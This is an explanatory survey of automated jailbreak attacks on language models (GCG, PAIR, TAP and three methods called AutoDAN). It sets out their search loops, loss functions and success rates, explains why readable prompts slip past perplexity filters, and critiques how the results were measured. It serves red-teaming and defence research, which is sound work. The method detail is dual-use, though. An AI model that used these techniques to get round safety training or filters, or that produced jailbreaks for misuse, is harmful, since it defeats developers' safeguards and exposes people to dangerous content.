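# Language models that write readable jailbreaks: PAIR, AutoDAN, AdvPrompter, their costs and their success rates

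## What a jailbreak is, and why attackers want readable ones

A jailbreak is a prompt that makes a language model produce content its developer trained it to refuse. People began writing jailbreaks by hand in late 2022, within weeks of ChatGPT's release, and in 2023 researchers began building programs to write them. Some of these programs use a language model to write the prompts, which read as ordinary English. The best known are PAIR, AdvPrompter, and a group of methods that share the name AutoDAN.

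Attackers came to want readable jailbreaks because, in 2023, they could either write prompts slowly by hand or use an automatic search whose output a very simple filter could catch. They wanted readability even though nobody at the company running a chatbot reads most of the prompts.

### Refusal, and who does what in an attack

A model that has only learned to predict web text will continue a harmful request about as readily as a harmless one. Developers therefore train it further, often with reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare the model's replies and training shifts the model towards the kind they preferred. *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual result as a refusal mechanism: the model identifies a request as harmful and declines to carry it out. Researchers call such a model "aligned", a much narrower use of the word than elsewhere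 in AI safety.

Language models usually refuse harmful requests that are stated plainly. Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, sent 388 such requests to the commercial models of the day. GPT-3.5 complied with 1.8% of them, GPT-4 with 8.0%, and two versions of Claude and Google's PaLM-2 with none. Mia, Wu and colleagues (2026), who surveyed 116 jailbreak attacks, report that newer models often refuse plain requests more reliably than older ones, but that automated attacks still succeed against them.

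An attack has three parts. The target model is the one under attack. Something has to produce the prompts, and where that something is itself a language model, it goes by the name of attacker model. A judge then decides whether the target's reply counts as a success; it may be a person, a list of refusal phrases, a trained classifier or another language model. Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues (2024), in *JailbreakBench*, put the whole task in one line:

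$$\text{find } P \quad \text{such that} \quad \mathrm{JUDGE}(\mathrm{LLM}(P),\, G) = \text{True}$$

Here $P$ is a prompt of any length, $G$ is the harmful goal and $\mathrm{LLM}(P)$ is the target's reply. The definition doesn't restrict $P$, so a page of gibberish counts as a jailbreak if it works.

The attacker's access to the target model limits the choice of attack. With black-box access, the attacker can only send prompts and read the text that comes back. Grey-box access adds the probabilities that the target assigned to its output tokens, which are words or pieces of words. With white-box access, the attacker has the model's weights and can compute gradients, which show how a small change in the input would change the output. The JailbreakBench leaderboard labels attacks by these three levels, but usage varies. *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*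 (Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues, 2023) uses "gray-box" for an attacker who cannot see the weights or key parts of the defence. Someone with only black-box access to a commercial model can also use a transfer attack, which means searching for a prompt on an open model and then trying it on the commercial one.

### Counting successes

The standard measure is the attack success rate, or ASR, the share of tested harmful requests for which the judge records a success. In notation adapted from Mazeika and colleagues, with $x_i$ the prompt for request $y_i$, $f$ the target and $c$ a judge that returns 1 or 0,

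$$\mathrm{ASR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} c\big(f(x_i),\, y_i\big).$$

A variant, ASR@k, counts a request as broken if at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds, and it can be much higher. The best single prompt that Zou and colleagues transferred to GPT-4 worked on 34.5% of requests, while at least one of their four prompts worked on 46.9%. The rate also depends on the judge, and researchers disagree about which judge to trust.

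Three test sets supply most of the requests. AdvBench, which Zou and colleagues built for their attack, has 500 harmful instructions and 500 harmful strings that the target must reproduce exactly. JailbreakBench has 100 harmful behaviours, each paired with a benign request on the same topic so that testers can spot a model that refuses everything. HarmBench has 510 behaviours, 400 in text and 110 that involve an image. Some of them depend on supplied context, so a search engine would be nearly useless for answering them.

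### Prompts written by hand

The most famous early jailbreaks were the "Do Anything Now" (DAN) prompts, which told ChatGPT to play a character free of its developer's rules. In *Do Anything Now*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023) gathered 15,140 prompts shared on Reddit, Discord and prompt-sharing websites and in open datasets between December 2022 and December 2023, and identified 1,405 of them as jailbreaks. The jailbreaks averaged 555 tokens, about one and a half times the length of an ordinary shared prompt.

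The effort people put into writing jailbreaks by hand varied widely. Of the 803 accounts that posted jailbreaks, 79% did so only once, while 28 continued for more than 100 days. The most prolific account, on Discord, refined and shared 36 prompts over 250 days. *Don't Listen To Me* (2024) reports a user study of how 92 participants with varied expertise wrote jailbreaks. Their methods then informed a prototype for generating jailbreaks automatically.

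Such prompts are also often easy for a provider to patch, according to Zou and colleagues. Shen and colleagues tested 55 of them, drawn from the 11 largest families, on three versions of GPT-3.5. The average success rate barely changed between the March 2023 version (68.5%) and the June version (67.1%), but fell to 10.3% on the November version. The best prompt's success rate fell from 99.8% to 47.7%.

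When the researchers put the prompts that had stopped working around a harmless question, such as the sum of one and one, the November model still refused. They suspected that OpenAI had added an undisclosed safeguard against the prompts themselves. If so, rewording should help, and it did. Typos in a tenth of the words brought the best prompt's success rate back up to 85.7%, and paraphrases by a language model brought it to 71.4%. The underlying trick still worked on this model, and the prompts had failed mostly because of their wording. An attacker would therefore benefit from a machine that could keep supplying new wording.

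### GCG and the affirmative opening

Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG) is an automated attack that Zou and colleagues published in July 2023. It leaves the harmful request unchanged and searches for an adversarial suffix, a string of about 20 tokens to put after the request.

A search needs a score to improve, and the obvious candidate, the probability of a harmful answer, is hard to compute because a request has a vast number of possible harmful answers. Zou and colleagues instead scored the opening of the reply. They wanted the target to begin with a phrase such as "Sure, here is", followed by a restatement of the request, on the theory that a model which has started to comply will usually carry on. Let $x_{1:n}$ be the tokens of the whole prompt, suffix included, and let $x^{\star}_{n+1:n+H}$ be the $H$ tokens of the desired opening. The loss, the quantity that the search tries to make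 small, is

$$\mathcal{L}(x_{1:n}) = -\log p\big(x^{\star}_{n+1:n+H} \mid x_{1:n}\big) = -\sum_{i=1}^{H} \log p\big(x^{\star}_{n+i} \mid x_{1:n},\, x^{\star}_{n+1:n+i-1}\big).$$

The loss is zero if the target model is certain to open with "Sure" and a restatement of the request. The opening includes the restatement because a suffix could make "Sure" alone likely by changing the subject, for instance by telling the model to forget the request and tell a joke.

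GCG then lowers this loss one token at a time:

1. It computes the gradient of the loss at every position in the suffix and, from that, lists the 256 replacement tokens that look most promising at each position.
2. It draws 512 single-token swaps at random from those lists and runs the model on each, to get the true loss.
3. It keeps the best swap and starts again, for 500 rounds.

That comes to about 256,000 model evaluations for one request. The gradient step needs white-box access. Computing the loss alone still requires the target's probabilities, so an attacker who sees only text has to guide the search with something else, such as a judge's verdict.

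GCG was very effective against the open models of the time. It broke Vicuna-7B, a small open chat model, on 99 of 100 AdvBench instructions, and Meta's more cautious Llama-2-7B-Chat on 56. A single suffix optimised over 25 requests at once also worked on 98% of requests outside that set for Vicuna and 84% for Llama-2.

The loss measures only whether the target starts to agree, and a reply can start with "Sure" without giving the attacker anything useful. To test how much this matters, Zhu, Amos and colleagues (2024), in *AdvPrefix*, ran 800 GCG attacks on Llama-2, Llama-3, Llama-3.1 and Gemma-2 and labelled every reply by hand. About 90% of the attacks failed. Attacks with low loss drew fewer outright refusals but more replies that stopped after the opening sentence or wandered off the request, and their failure rate stayed above 80%. One model, asked about planting a bomb on a plane, agreed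 and then gave gardening advice. Even when the researchers typed the affirmative opening into the model's reply themselves, which makes the loss irrelevant, most completions were useless to an attacker.

These figures look much worse for GCG than the 2023 ones. Part of the drop comes from newer models, and part probably comes from a stricter definition of success, since Zhu and colleagues required a complete and realistic answer. GCG's fixed target for the opening of the reply also contributed. Llama-3 seldom starts a reply with "Sure" and often starts with "Here", so GCG was optimizing for an unnatural phrase. With openings chosen to suit the model, GCG's success rate on Llama-3 rose from 16% to 70%. Zou and colleagues had seen a related problem in their transfer attacks. Success against other companies' models rose during the first half of the search and then fell, although the loss was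 not getting worse.

### Perplexity, and why a threshold catches GCG

GCG's suffixes are gibberish made of word fragments and punctuation. *A Closer Look at Adversarial Suffix Learning for Jailbreaking LLMs* (2025) attributes this to the loss, which has no term that rewards fluency. The search takes whichever token helps the attack most, and with many thousands in the vocabulary, that is rarely the one a writer would have put next.

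Perplexity turns this strangeness into a number. For a text $x$ of $t$ tokens, Alon and Kamfonas (2023), in *Detecting Language Model Attacks with Perplexity*, give the definition as

$$\mathrm{PPL}(x) = \exp\left[-\frac{1}{t}\sum_{i=1}^{t} \log p(x_i \mid x_{<i})\right],$$

where $p(x_i \mid x_{<i})$ is the probability that some language model gives to each token after seeing the ones before it. Take the sentence "Please close the door", treat each word as one token, and suppose the model gives the four words probabilities of 0.05, 0.5, 0.8 and 0.5. (These numbers are invented.) Their product is 0.01, its natural logarithm is −4.61, the average per token is −1.15, and the perplexity is $e^{1.15}$, or about 3.2. Now take four tokens in no sensible order, say "door ;] oblique plus", with probabilities of 0.001, 0.0005, 0.002 and 0.0001. The product is $10^{-13}$, the average logarithm is −7.48,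 and the perplexity is about 1,780. Loosely, the model was choosing among three likely continuations at each step of the sentence and among nearly two thousand in the jumble.

Real perplexities for short texts are higher than the one in the toy sentence. *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models* (2024) reports a perplexity of 137 for "This film is good" under GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. Adding a second "d" to the last word raises it to 1,045. Perplexity is sensitive to odd spelling and has little to do with meaning or harm.

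A defender can filter prompts by perplexity without judging whether they are harmful. Jain and colleagues set their threshold at the highest perplexity of any plain AdvBench request, so their filter let all of those harmful requests through to the model. On five open models, it let through at most 1% of the prompts with GCG suffixes. A single threshold catches these prompts because they all score so high. When Alon and Kamfonas generated over 1,400 GCG prompts and scored them with GPT-2, nearly 90% had a perplexity above 1,000, and all the relevant ones were above 200. Letting harmless prompts through is harder. Jain and colleagues' filter blocked some ordinary instructions, and some harmless prompts, especially short ones and ones containing code, score as high as GCG prompts or even ten times higher. Alon and Kamfonas therefore judged a threshold alone inadequate for realistic traffic and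 added prompt length as a second signal. When Jain and colleagues added a fluency term to GCG's loss to lower the suffixes' perplexity, the suffixes had stopped working by the time they looked normal.

The DAN prompts didn't have this problem because people wrote them, and GPT-2 gives them a perplexity similar to that of other text. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) reports the same pattern in the related field of indirect prompt injection, where a perplexity threshold did very well against unreadable attacks and poorly against readable ones.

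Attackers want readable prompts mainly because perplexity filters can catch unreadable ones. *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* (2024) calls low perplexity "a de facto constraint that attacks must satisfy". Jain and colleagues point out that an attack gains little from looking innocent to people, who do not check the inputs to a language model, but a filter does check them. Chao, Robey and colleagues, who introduced PAIR in *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries* (2023), also credit readability with helping their prompts transfer between models. A readable prompt also gives a tester some idea of what fooled the target, unlike a row of fragments.

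### Who uses these methods, and what they pay

Mazeika and colleagues point out that companies attack their own models before release to find and fix weaknesses, and that human testers cannot cover the range of inputs a public model will receive. Developers can also use successful attacks in safety training as examples of what to refuse, and *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (2026) singles out this use of HarmBench.

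Someone who wants the harmful answer can use the same program, and Shen and colleagues note that jailbreak prompts increasingly appear in underground services. Researchers have handled this risk in different ways. Zou and colleagues sent their preliminary results to OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic before publishing, and Alon and Kamfonas blacked out parts of the new attack strings they printed. The JailbreakBench team released working prompts, arguing that defenders need them for training and that nobody can reproduce results without them.

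An attack requires some mixture of four resources. The first is computing for the search that each new request needs. Alon and Kamfonas spent 50 hours on a high-end A100 graphics processor to attack 67 requests with GCG, about 45 minutes per request. The second is training done once, in advance, after which each prompt takes little computing to produce. AdvPrompter works this way, and GCG's reusable suffixes were an earlier step in that direction. The third is queries to the target, which a provider can charge for, limit or notice. The fourth is human prototypes, jailbreaks that a person wrote and that an automated search takes as its starting point. *AutoDAN* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2023) starts from a prototype because doing so shrinks the space to search, while GCG needs no prototype but has to search more. Reusing a DAN prompt takes a single query, because someone on Discord has already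 put in the time to write it.

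## How PAIR uses one language model to attack another

PAIR (Prompt Automatic Iterative Refinement) automates what people on Reddit and Discord did by hand: write a prompt, read the refusal, change the wording and try again. Chao and colleagues published the method in October 2023 and revised their paper in July 2024, with a larger experiment and a new attacker model. PAIR needs only black-box access to the target. The attacker can also be a hosted model, so a person without a graphics processor can run the whole search.

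### One round of the search

Before the first round, the attacker model receives a long set of written instructions that name the harmful goal and describe the task. Each round then has four steps:

1. The attacker model writes a short assessment of the previous attempt, with ideas for improving it, and then a new prompt. The first round has no previous attempt, so the program fills in a blank assessment.
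2. The program sends the new prompt to the target model, which replies.
3. The judge scores the reply.
4. If the judge records a success, the search ends and returns the prompt. Otherwise the program adds the prompt, the reply and the score to the attacker's conversation history, and the next round begins.

Write $q_A$ and $q_T$ for the distributions from which the attacker and the target draw their text, and $C_k$ for the history after round $k$, with $C_0$ empty. One round is then

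$$P_k \sim q_A(C_{k-1}), \qquad R_k \sim q_T(P_k), \qquad S_k = \mathrm{JUDGE}(P_k, R_k), \qquad C_k = C_{k-1} + [P_k, R_k, S_k].$$

The attacker uses the whole history to write each prompt, but the target receives only the latest prompt, with no sign of earlier attempts. A finished jailbreak is therefore a single message that works without any earlier conversation, so other people can reuse it.

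The attacker writes an assessment because language models tend to do better at a task when they write out some reasoning before the answer. Chao and colleagues print one exchange in which the attacker tried to get a phishing email from Claude 2. The first prompt failed. The attacker noted this in its assessment and proposed a hypothetical scenario, and a prompt built on that scenario succeeded.

The program has to separate the assessment from the prompt, so the attacker must write both in a fixed format. With open models, the program supplies the first few characters of the attacker's output and cuts the output off at the closing bracket. It couldn't do this with GPT-3.5, which tended to invent an assessment in the first round, when there was nothing to assess.

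The attacker gets the target's reply and the judge's score as feedback. In the 2023 version, GPT-4 scored each reply from 1 to 10, and only a 10 counted as a jailbreak. In the revised experiment, the judge was Llama Guard, a classifier from Meta that labels a reply safe or unsafe, so the score gave the attacker much less information. In both versions, the same judge decides when to stop the search and whether the attack succeeded, so if it wrongly labels a harmless reply harmful, PAIR stops and counts a success.

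### Thirty conversations at once

A single conversation can easily get stuck on a bad idea, so PAIR runs $N$ conversations in parallel, which the paper calls streams, for at most $K$ rounds each. The query budget for one harmful request is $N \times K$, which was $20 \times 3 = 60$ in the 2023 experiment and $30 \times 3 = 90$ in the revised one. A PAIR success rate is therefore an ASR@k, with k equal to the query budget.

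Chao and colleagues chose short conversations after testing longer ones. They attacked GPT-3.5 on thirty requests with up to eight rounds per stream, and found that a jailbreak was most likely in the first or second round. Conversations of more than 50 rounds worked less well, possibly because the attacker model fell into loops.

The streams differ only because the attacker's output is random. Chao and colleagues sampled the attacker at a temperature of one, which gives varied text, and the target at a temperature of zero, which gives essentially the same reply to the same prompt every time. Sending the target the same prompt again would therefore gain nothing.

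### Results on the models of 2023

The 2023 experiment used 50 requests from AdvBench, with Vicuna-13B as the attacker and GPT-4 as the judge. The revised experiment used the 100 harmful behaviours of JailbreakBench, with Mistral's open model Mixtral as the attacker.

| Target | 2023 experiment (50 requests) | Revised experiment (100 requests) |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-13B | 100% | 88% |
| GPT-3.5 | 60% | 51% |
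| GPT-4 | 62% | 48% |
| PaLM-2 | 72% | not tested |
| Gemini Pro | not tested | 73% |
| Llama-2-7B | 10% | 4% |
| Claude 1 | 6% | 3% |
| Claude 2 | 6% | 0% |

The two columns aren't strictly comparable, because they used different requests, attackers, judges and query budgets. But in both, PAIR jailbroke Vicuna almost every time, the OpenAI models about half the time, and Llama-2 and Claude hardly ever.

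Llama-2 is the awkward case for readable attacks. On the 50 AdvBench requests GCG broke it 54% of the time, against PAIR's 10%. Chao and colleagues suggest that Meta's extensive safety training had prepared Llama-2 for attacks in ordinary language. An attacker with the weights of a cautious model was better off with gibberish, at least if no filter stood in the way. PAIR's advantages were that it didn't need the weights and that it used dozens of queries instead of GCG's 256,000. (The "twenty queries" in the paper's title refers to an average over successful attacks only.)

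The paper also compared PAIR with ten popular hand-written templates from a jailbreak-sharing website. The comparison favours PAIR because the templates' result is an average over all ten, while PAIR could make up to 90 attempts at each request.

Readability should also help a prompt work on other models, and the 2023 transfer results give this some support. Of the prompts that had broken GPT-4, 60% also worked on Vicuna, 43% on GPT-3.5, 27% on PaLM-2 and 3% on Llama-2. Of those that had broken Vicuna, a much easier target, only 12% worked on GPT-3.5, 6% on GPT-4 and 18% on PaLM-2. No transferred prompt worked on either Claude model.

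GCG's suffixes for Vicuna transferred to GPT-3.5 at 10%, GPT-4 at 4% and PaLM-2 at 6%. With about 50 prompts per method, PAIR led by only one prompt on GPT-3.5, one on GPT-4 and six on PaLM-2, which is weak evidence that its prompts generally transfer better. *Tree of Attacks* (Mehrotra, Zampetakis and colleagues, 2023) later found a clearer gap when it transferred prompts from Vicuna to GPT-4, where eight of 47 PAIR prompts worked and none of 50 GCG prompts did. OpenAI may have patched its models against GCG in the meantime, which could explain part of the gap.

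### What people still write

Chao and colleagues describe PAIR as running without human intervention, which is true of the search, but people wrote the attacker's instructions, and those matter a lot.

The revised version has three instruction templates, each based on one way to persuade the target: role-play, logical argument or an appeal to authority. Each template describes the strategy, gives sample prompts and explains why each works, and includes typical target replies with suitable assessments. It also gives the attacker an affirmative opening to aim for in the target's reply, the same kind that GCG optimises for. The sample prompts for logical argument come from another research group's paper.

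Role-play accounted for 82 of the 88 successes against Vicuna. The DAN prompts also rely on role-play, but PAIR automates the rewording.

Chao and colleagues tested how much the sample prompts contribute by removing them and attacking Vicuna again. The success rate fell from 93% to 76%. Removing the self-assessment instead lowered it to 87%. The 2023 version of the paper reports the same two tests against PaLM-2, where the self-assessment mattered more. Success fell from 72% to 70% without the sample prompts and to 56% without the self-assessment. Some of the difference between the two sets of results is probably noise. The unaltered method scored 93% in the Vicuna test but 88% against the same model in the main experiment, so the six-point drop from removing the self-assessment is hard to interpret. The 17-point drop from removing the sample prompts is more convincing. In the 2023 tests,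 the attacker also wrote more direct and less inventive prompts when it had no samples.

The choice of attacker model mattered about as much. With Vicuna as the target, PAIR's success rate was 88% with Mixtral as the attacker, 78% with Vicuna and 69% with GPT-3.5. GPT-3.5 was stronger than Vicuna on standard benchmarks, so general ability doesn't explain the ranking. Chao and colleagues suspect that GPT-3.5 did worse because of its safety training and because they lacked control over its output format. They had ruled out Llama-2 as an attacker because it often refused even harmless requests.

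### Refinement, or many first tries?

PAIR's name credits refinement, but a method that sends up to 90 different prompts could also succeed by sheer number. If each prompt has an independent chance $p$ of working, the chance that at least one of $n$ prompts works is

$$1 - (1-p)^n.$$

Suppose an attacker ignores the history and each of its prompts has a 5% chance of succeeding. Thirty streams would succeed on 79% of requests in the first round, another 17% in the second and 4% in the third, for a total of 99%. Even without learning from earlier attempts, this attacker would get nearly all its successes in the first two rounds, as PAIR does in its own results.

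The concentration of successes in the early rounds doesn't prove that refinement is useless. PAIR stops working on a request once it succeeds, so the third round includes only requests that failed in the first two. A low success rate there could mean that refinement isn't helping, or that the remaining requests are hard. A later study, *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026), found the same pattern against Anthropic's Opus 4.8, with PAIR's successes concentrated in the first two rounds.

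Repeating a plain request many times can work nearly as well as a jailbreak. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, sent 160 requests to Llama-2-7B without a jailbreak and sampled 50 replies to each at a very high temperature. At least one reply counted as harmful for 83% of the requests. In an earlier study with a similar judge, the best of 17 published jailbreaks scored 88% on the same model. Many of the 160 requests were mild, and some asked for nothing that a provider would forbid, so the 83% is weak evidence of how dangerous Llama-2 was. But a method that makes dozens of attempts per request has to beat plain repetition before its success can be credited to its design.

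PAIR's target runs at temperature zero, which rules out this shortcut. The equivalent baseline for PAIR would be 90 streams of one round each, with the same instructions and no feedback. Comparing that with 30 streams of three rounds would show how much refinement helps when the number of queries is equal.

The self-assessment test gives some indirect evidence that the later rounds help. The assessment is blank in the first round, so removing it should mostly affect later ones, and success fell by 16 points on PaLM-2 and six on Vicuna. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, a 2026 study, suggests the same for newer targets. Prompts from an attacker model failed when the researchers sent them only once, so the researchers used PAIR to refine them. However, PAIR also makes extra attempts, which may have helped as much as the refinement.

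### TAP: a tree in place of separate conversations

Mehrotra and colleagues found two faults in the prompts that PAIR's attacker writes. Many of the first prompts followed nearly identical strategies, probably because every stream starts from the same empty history, so thirty streams amount to fewer than thirty independent attempts. Most of the attacker's prompts were also off-topic, meaning that they no longer asked for the harmful information, so a reply to them couldn't count as a success. After one off-topic prompt, the next was considerably more likely to be off-topic too, so the history that is meant to help the attacker can also make its prompts worse.

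Their method, Tree of Attacks with Pruning (TAP), keeps PAIR's attacker, target and judge but arranges the attempts as a tree. It repeats these steps:

1. For each prompt it has kept, the attacker model writes four variations, using that prompt's conversation history.
2. An evaluator model checks whether each variation still asks for the original information, and the program discards those that don't.
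3. The program sends the rest to the target. The evaluator scores the replies, and the search stops if one is a jailbreak.
4. If more than ten prompts remain, the program keeps the ten with the highest scores.

The search goes at most ten levels deep and can make up to 400 queries, but it never sends discarded variations to the target, and most searches end early. PAIR is the special case that generates one variation per step and discards none.

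Mehrotra and colleagues tested TAP and the 2023 version of PAIR, which was capped at 60 queries, on the same 50 AdvBench requests. Both methods used Vicuna as the attacker and GPT-4 as the evaluator. The researchers also graded the replies themselves, without seeing which method had produced each one. The query figures are averages over all requests, including those where the attack failed.

| Target | PAIR, GPT-4's verdict | TAP, GPT-4's verdict | PAIR, human verdict | TAP, human verdict | PAIR, mean queries | TAP, mean queries |
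|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-13B | 94% | 98% | 82% | 84% | 14.7 | 11.8 |
| GPT-3.5 | 56% | 76% | 68% | 80% | 37.7 | 23.1 |
| GPT-4 | 60% | 90% | 60% | 74% | 39.6 | 28.8 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 44% | 84% | 58% | 76% | 47.1 | 22.5 |
| GPT-4o | 78% | 94% | 62% | 88% | 40.3 | 16.2 |
| PaLM-2 | 86% | 98% | 62% | 70% | 27.6 | 16.2 |
| Gemini Pro | 81% | 96% | 62% | 76% | 11.3 | 12.4 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 24% | 60% | 22% | 42% | 55.0 | 116.2 |
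| Llama-2-7B | 0% | 4% | 0% | 4% | 60.0 | 66.4 |

TAP had a higher success rate than PAIR on every model, usually with fewer queries. On Claude 3 Opus it used more than twice as many queries as PAIR, so some of its lead there may come from its higher query cap. When humans judged the results instead of GPT-4, TAP's lead on GPT-4 Turbo fell from 40 points to 18. The human judges also counted more PAIR successes on that model than GPT-4 did, which is hard to reconcile with the paper's estimate that GPT-4 missed no real jailbreaks.

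TAP depends heavily on its evaluator. With GPT-3.5 as the evaluator, success against GPT-4 Turbo fell from 84% to 4%, because GPT-3.5 repeatedly misclassified failed attempts as jailbreaks, which ended the search too soon.

TAP's prompts transferred to other models about as well as PAIR's. Of the 42 that had broken GPT-4 Turbo, 24 also broke GPT-4, six broke Claude 3 Opus and none broke Llama-2. PAIR had only 22 such prompts. Of these, 18 broke GPT-4, seven broke Claude 3 Opus and none broke Llama-2. A larger share of PAIR's prompts transferred, but Mehrotra and colleagues suggest that this may be because PAIR succeeds only on requests that are easy on any model.

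They then removed one part of TAP at a time, with GPT-4 Turbo as the target. Without the off-topic check, success fell from 84% to 72% and the average number of queries rose from 22.5 to 55.4. Success probably fell despite the extra queries because off-topic prompts sometimes filled all ten places and pushed out the useful ones. Without branching, success fell to 48%, even though the researchers ran this version 40 times per request and counted the request as a success if any run worked.

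This bears on the refinement question because TAP without branching is close to PAIR with an off-topic check. Its success rate is 48%, barely better than PAIR's 44%, so nearly all of TAP's gain depends on the tree. The tree could help by following the most promising prompts, or simply by giving the attacker many different histories to start from. A smaller experiment in the paper helps separate these explanations. TAP reached 86% when the evaluator gave only a yes-or-no score, against 84% with scores from 1 to 10. Under a yes-or-no score all the failed prompts tie, and TAP breaks ties arbitrarily, so the ten it keeps are no more promising than the ones it drops. Variety is therefore the likelier explanation, at least on GPT-4 Turbo, and it fits the paper's own account of why branching helps.

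With simpler instructions that left out PAIR's sample prompts, TAP still jailbroke GPT-4 Turbo on 82% of requests, though it needed 35 queries on average. A better search can apparently replace some of the work people put into writing the instructions.

Feedback can guide an attacker, even though a refusal and a rough score don't guide it very far. *Adversarial Reasoning at Jailbreaking Time* (2025) describes an attack that ranks its prompts by a numerical loss and shows the ranking to a model that writes the feedback. Reversing the ranking also reversed the meaning of the feedback and lowered the success rate, so the order of the prompts evidently carried useful information.

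### How far to trust an inventor's own numbers

PAIR shows that one language model can write readable prompts that jailbreak another, through an ordinary interface and in fewer than 90 attempts. A few genuine jailbreaks are enough to prove this, and PAIR produced far more.

The exact percentages are less certain. With 100 requests, a result near 50% has a margin of error of about ten points, so the difference between 51% for GPT-3.5 and 48% for GPT-4 could be due to chance. The 0% for Claude 2 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%. Still, the 2023 figures held up fairly well when a competing group, Mehrotra and colleagues, repeated the experiment. They got 60% on GPT-4, where Chao and colleagues had reported 62%, and 56% on GPT-3.5, where the original figure was 60%. The largest difference was on PaLM-2, where the success rate was 86% in the repeat and 72% in the original. Mehrotra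 and colleagues attributed such differences to randomness in the attacker and to changes the companies had made to their models.

Claims that one method beats another deserve the most suspicion, because a method's inventors choose the terms of the comparison. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a method that varies the target's sampling settings, which reportedly had an 89% success rate on Llama-2-13B, compared with 31% for GCG. But the new method had 392 replies per request to choose from, while GCG had one. PAIR's comparison with hand-written templates has the same flaw to a lesser degree.

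PAIR's developers also helped build the tools for testing it. Robey's doctoral thesis, *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2024), presents PAIR, a defence called SmoothLLM and JailbreakBench in three consecutive chapters. This overlap isn't improper, and the benchmark is public, but the testing isn't independent. Mehrotra and colleagues took more precautions with TAP. They hid the method's name during grading and wrote 123 new requests after finishing most of their experiments, so that they couldn't have tuned TAP to them. TAP broke GPT-4 on 89% of the new requests and PAIR did so on 60%, almost the same rates as on the old ones. However, the new requests were variations on the old ones, so they test for overfitting only within a narrow range of topics.

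PAIR's success rate depends heavily on the target model. In the original experiments, with the same attacker, instructions and requests, it was 88% on Vicuna and zero on Claude 2. Experiments on 2023 models therefore can't give a success rate for 2026 models.

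## Three methods called AutoDAN

In October 2023, two unrelated papers introduced different attacks, both named AutoDAN. A year later, the group behind one of them extended its work in a third attack, AutoDAN-Turbo. All three are named after the hand-written DAN prompts and produce readable text, but they search for jailbreaks in different ways and need different access to the target model.

Liu and colleagues, in *AutoDAN: Generating Stealthy Jailbreak Prompts on Aligned Large Language Models*, use a genetic algorithm to generate new prompts from a human-written jailbreak. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *AutoDAN: Interpretable Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models*, build a suffix from scratch, one token at a time, using the target model's gradients. Liu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *AutoDAN-Turbo*, describe an attacker model that builds its own library of strategies.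 Xiaogeng Liu and Chaowei Xiao worked on both the genetic attack and AutoDAN-Turbo, but AutoDAN-Turbo's loop is much closer to PAIR's than to the genetic attack's.

Papers often call either of the two 2023 attacks just "AutoDAN", though "genetic AutoDAN" and "gradient AutoDAN" would be clearer. Even the AutoDAN-Turbo paper compares its method with plain "AutoDAN", listed with a 0.5% success rate on Llama-2-7B. That is probably the genetic version, since the figures come from HarmBench, which Liu and Xiao's group had cited as evidence about its own method.

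### Breeding prompts from a DAN prototype

A genetic algorithm keeps a population of candidate solutions, scores them, and combines and alters the better ones to make the next population. Liu and colleagues chose this kind of search because they thought gradients were a poor guide to choosing words in readable prose. They started from a DAN prompt because it had already worked in some settings, so a similar prompt might work better.

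The basic version works as follows:

1. GPT-4 rewrites the prototype many times without changing its length. The rewrites keep the prototype's meaning but vary its words and sentence structure, and they form the first population.
2. The program joins each prompt to the harmful request and computes its fitness, which is GCG's loss with the sign reversed, so prompts that make the affirmative opening likelier score higher.
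3. The top 10% of prompts pass unchanged into the next population.
4. The program fills the remaining places by drawing parents at random, with better odds for fitter prompts.
5. Parents go through crossover in pairs. Half the time, the two prompts exchange sentences at up to five points.
6. GPT-4 rewords about 1% of the resulting prompts, which is the mutation step.
7. The search stops when the target's reply contains no phrase from a list of typical refusals, or after 100 rounds.

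If $S_i$ is the fitness of prompt $i$, the chance of drawing it as a parent is

$$P_i = \frac{e^{S_i}}{\sum_j e^{S_j}}.$$

For example, three prompts with invented fitness scores of −1.0, −1.5 and −3.0 would have a 57%, 35% and 8% chance of being selected. The weakest prompt can still pass on a useful sentence, which helps keep the population varied.

Exchanging whole sentences doesn't change the words inside them, and in Liu and colleagues' tests this version tended to get stuck, so they added a second level of search, over words. The program gives each word the average fitness of the prompts that contain it, ignoring very common words and proper nouns. It then averages this score with the word's score from the previous round, which limits the effect of one lucky round. For example, if a word appears in two prompts with fitness −1.0 and −2.0, its average this round is −1.5. If its previous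 score was −1.1, its new score is −1.3. The highest-scoring words then replace near-synonyms in other prompts. The full method, called the hierarchical genetic algorithm, runs five rounds of word replacement for every round of sentence exchange.

The search uses no gradients, but it needs the probability of a reply the attacker has chosen. Commercial interfaces rarely provide this, so in practice the search runs on an open model.

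### What the genetic version achieved

Liu and colleagues ran a separate search for each of 520 AdvBench requests on three open chat models: Vicuna-7B, Guanaco-7B and Llama-2-7B-Chat. They counted a reply as a success if it contained none of the listed refusal phrases, and they measured perplexity with GPT-2.

| Attack | Vicuna: success | Vicuna: perplexity | Guanaco: success | Guanaco: perplexity | Llama-2: success | Llama-2: perplexity |
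|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAN prototype, unaltered | 34.2% | 23 | 36.2% | 23 | 2.3% | 23 |
| GCG | 97.1% | 1,532 | 98.1% | 459 | 45.4% | 1,028 |
| Genetic AutoDAN, sentences only | 97.3% | 37 | 98.3% | 39 | 56.2% | 40 |
| Genetic AutoDAN, full method | 97.7% | 46 | 98.5% | 39 | 60.8% | 54 |

Vicuna and Guanaco are so easy to jailbreak that they don't show which method is better. On Llama-2, the readable attack beat the unreadable one by 15 points. PAIR had done far worse than GCG on the same model, so this was the first good indication that Llama-2's safety training could fail against ordinary language.

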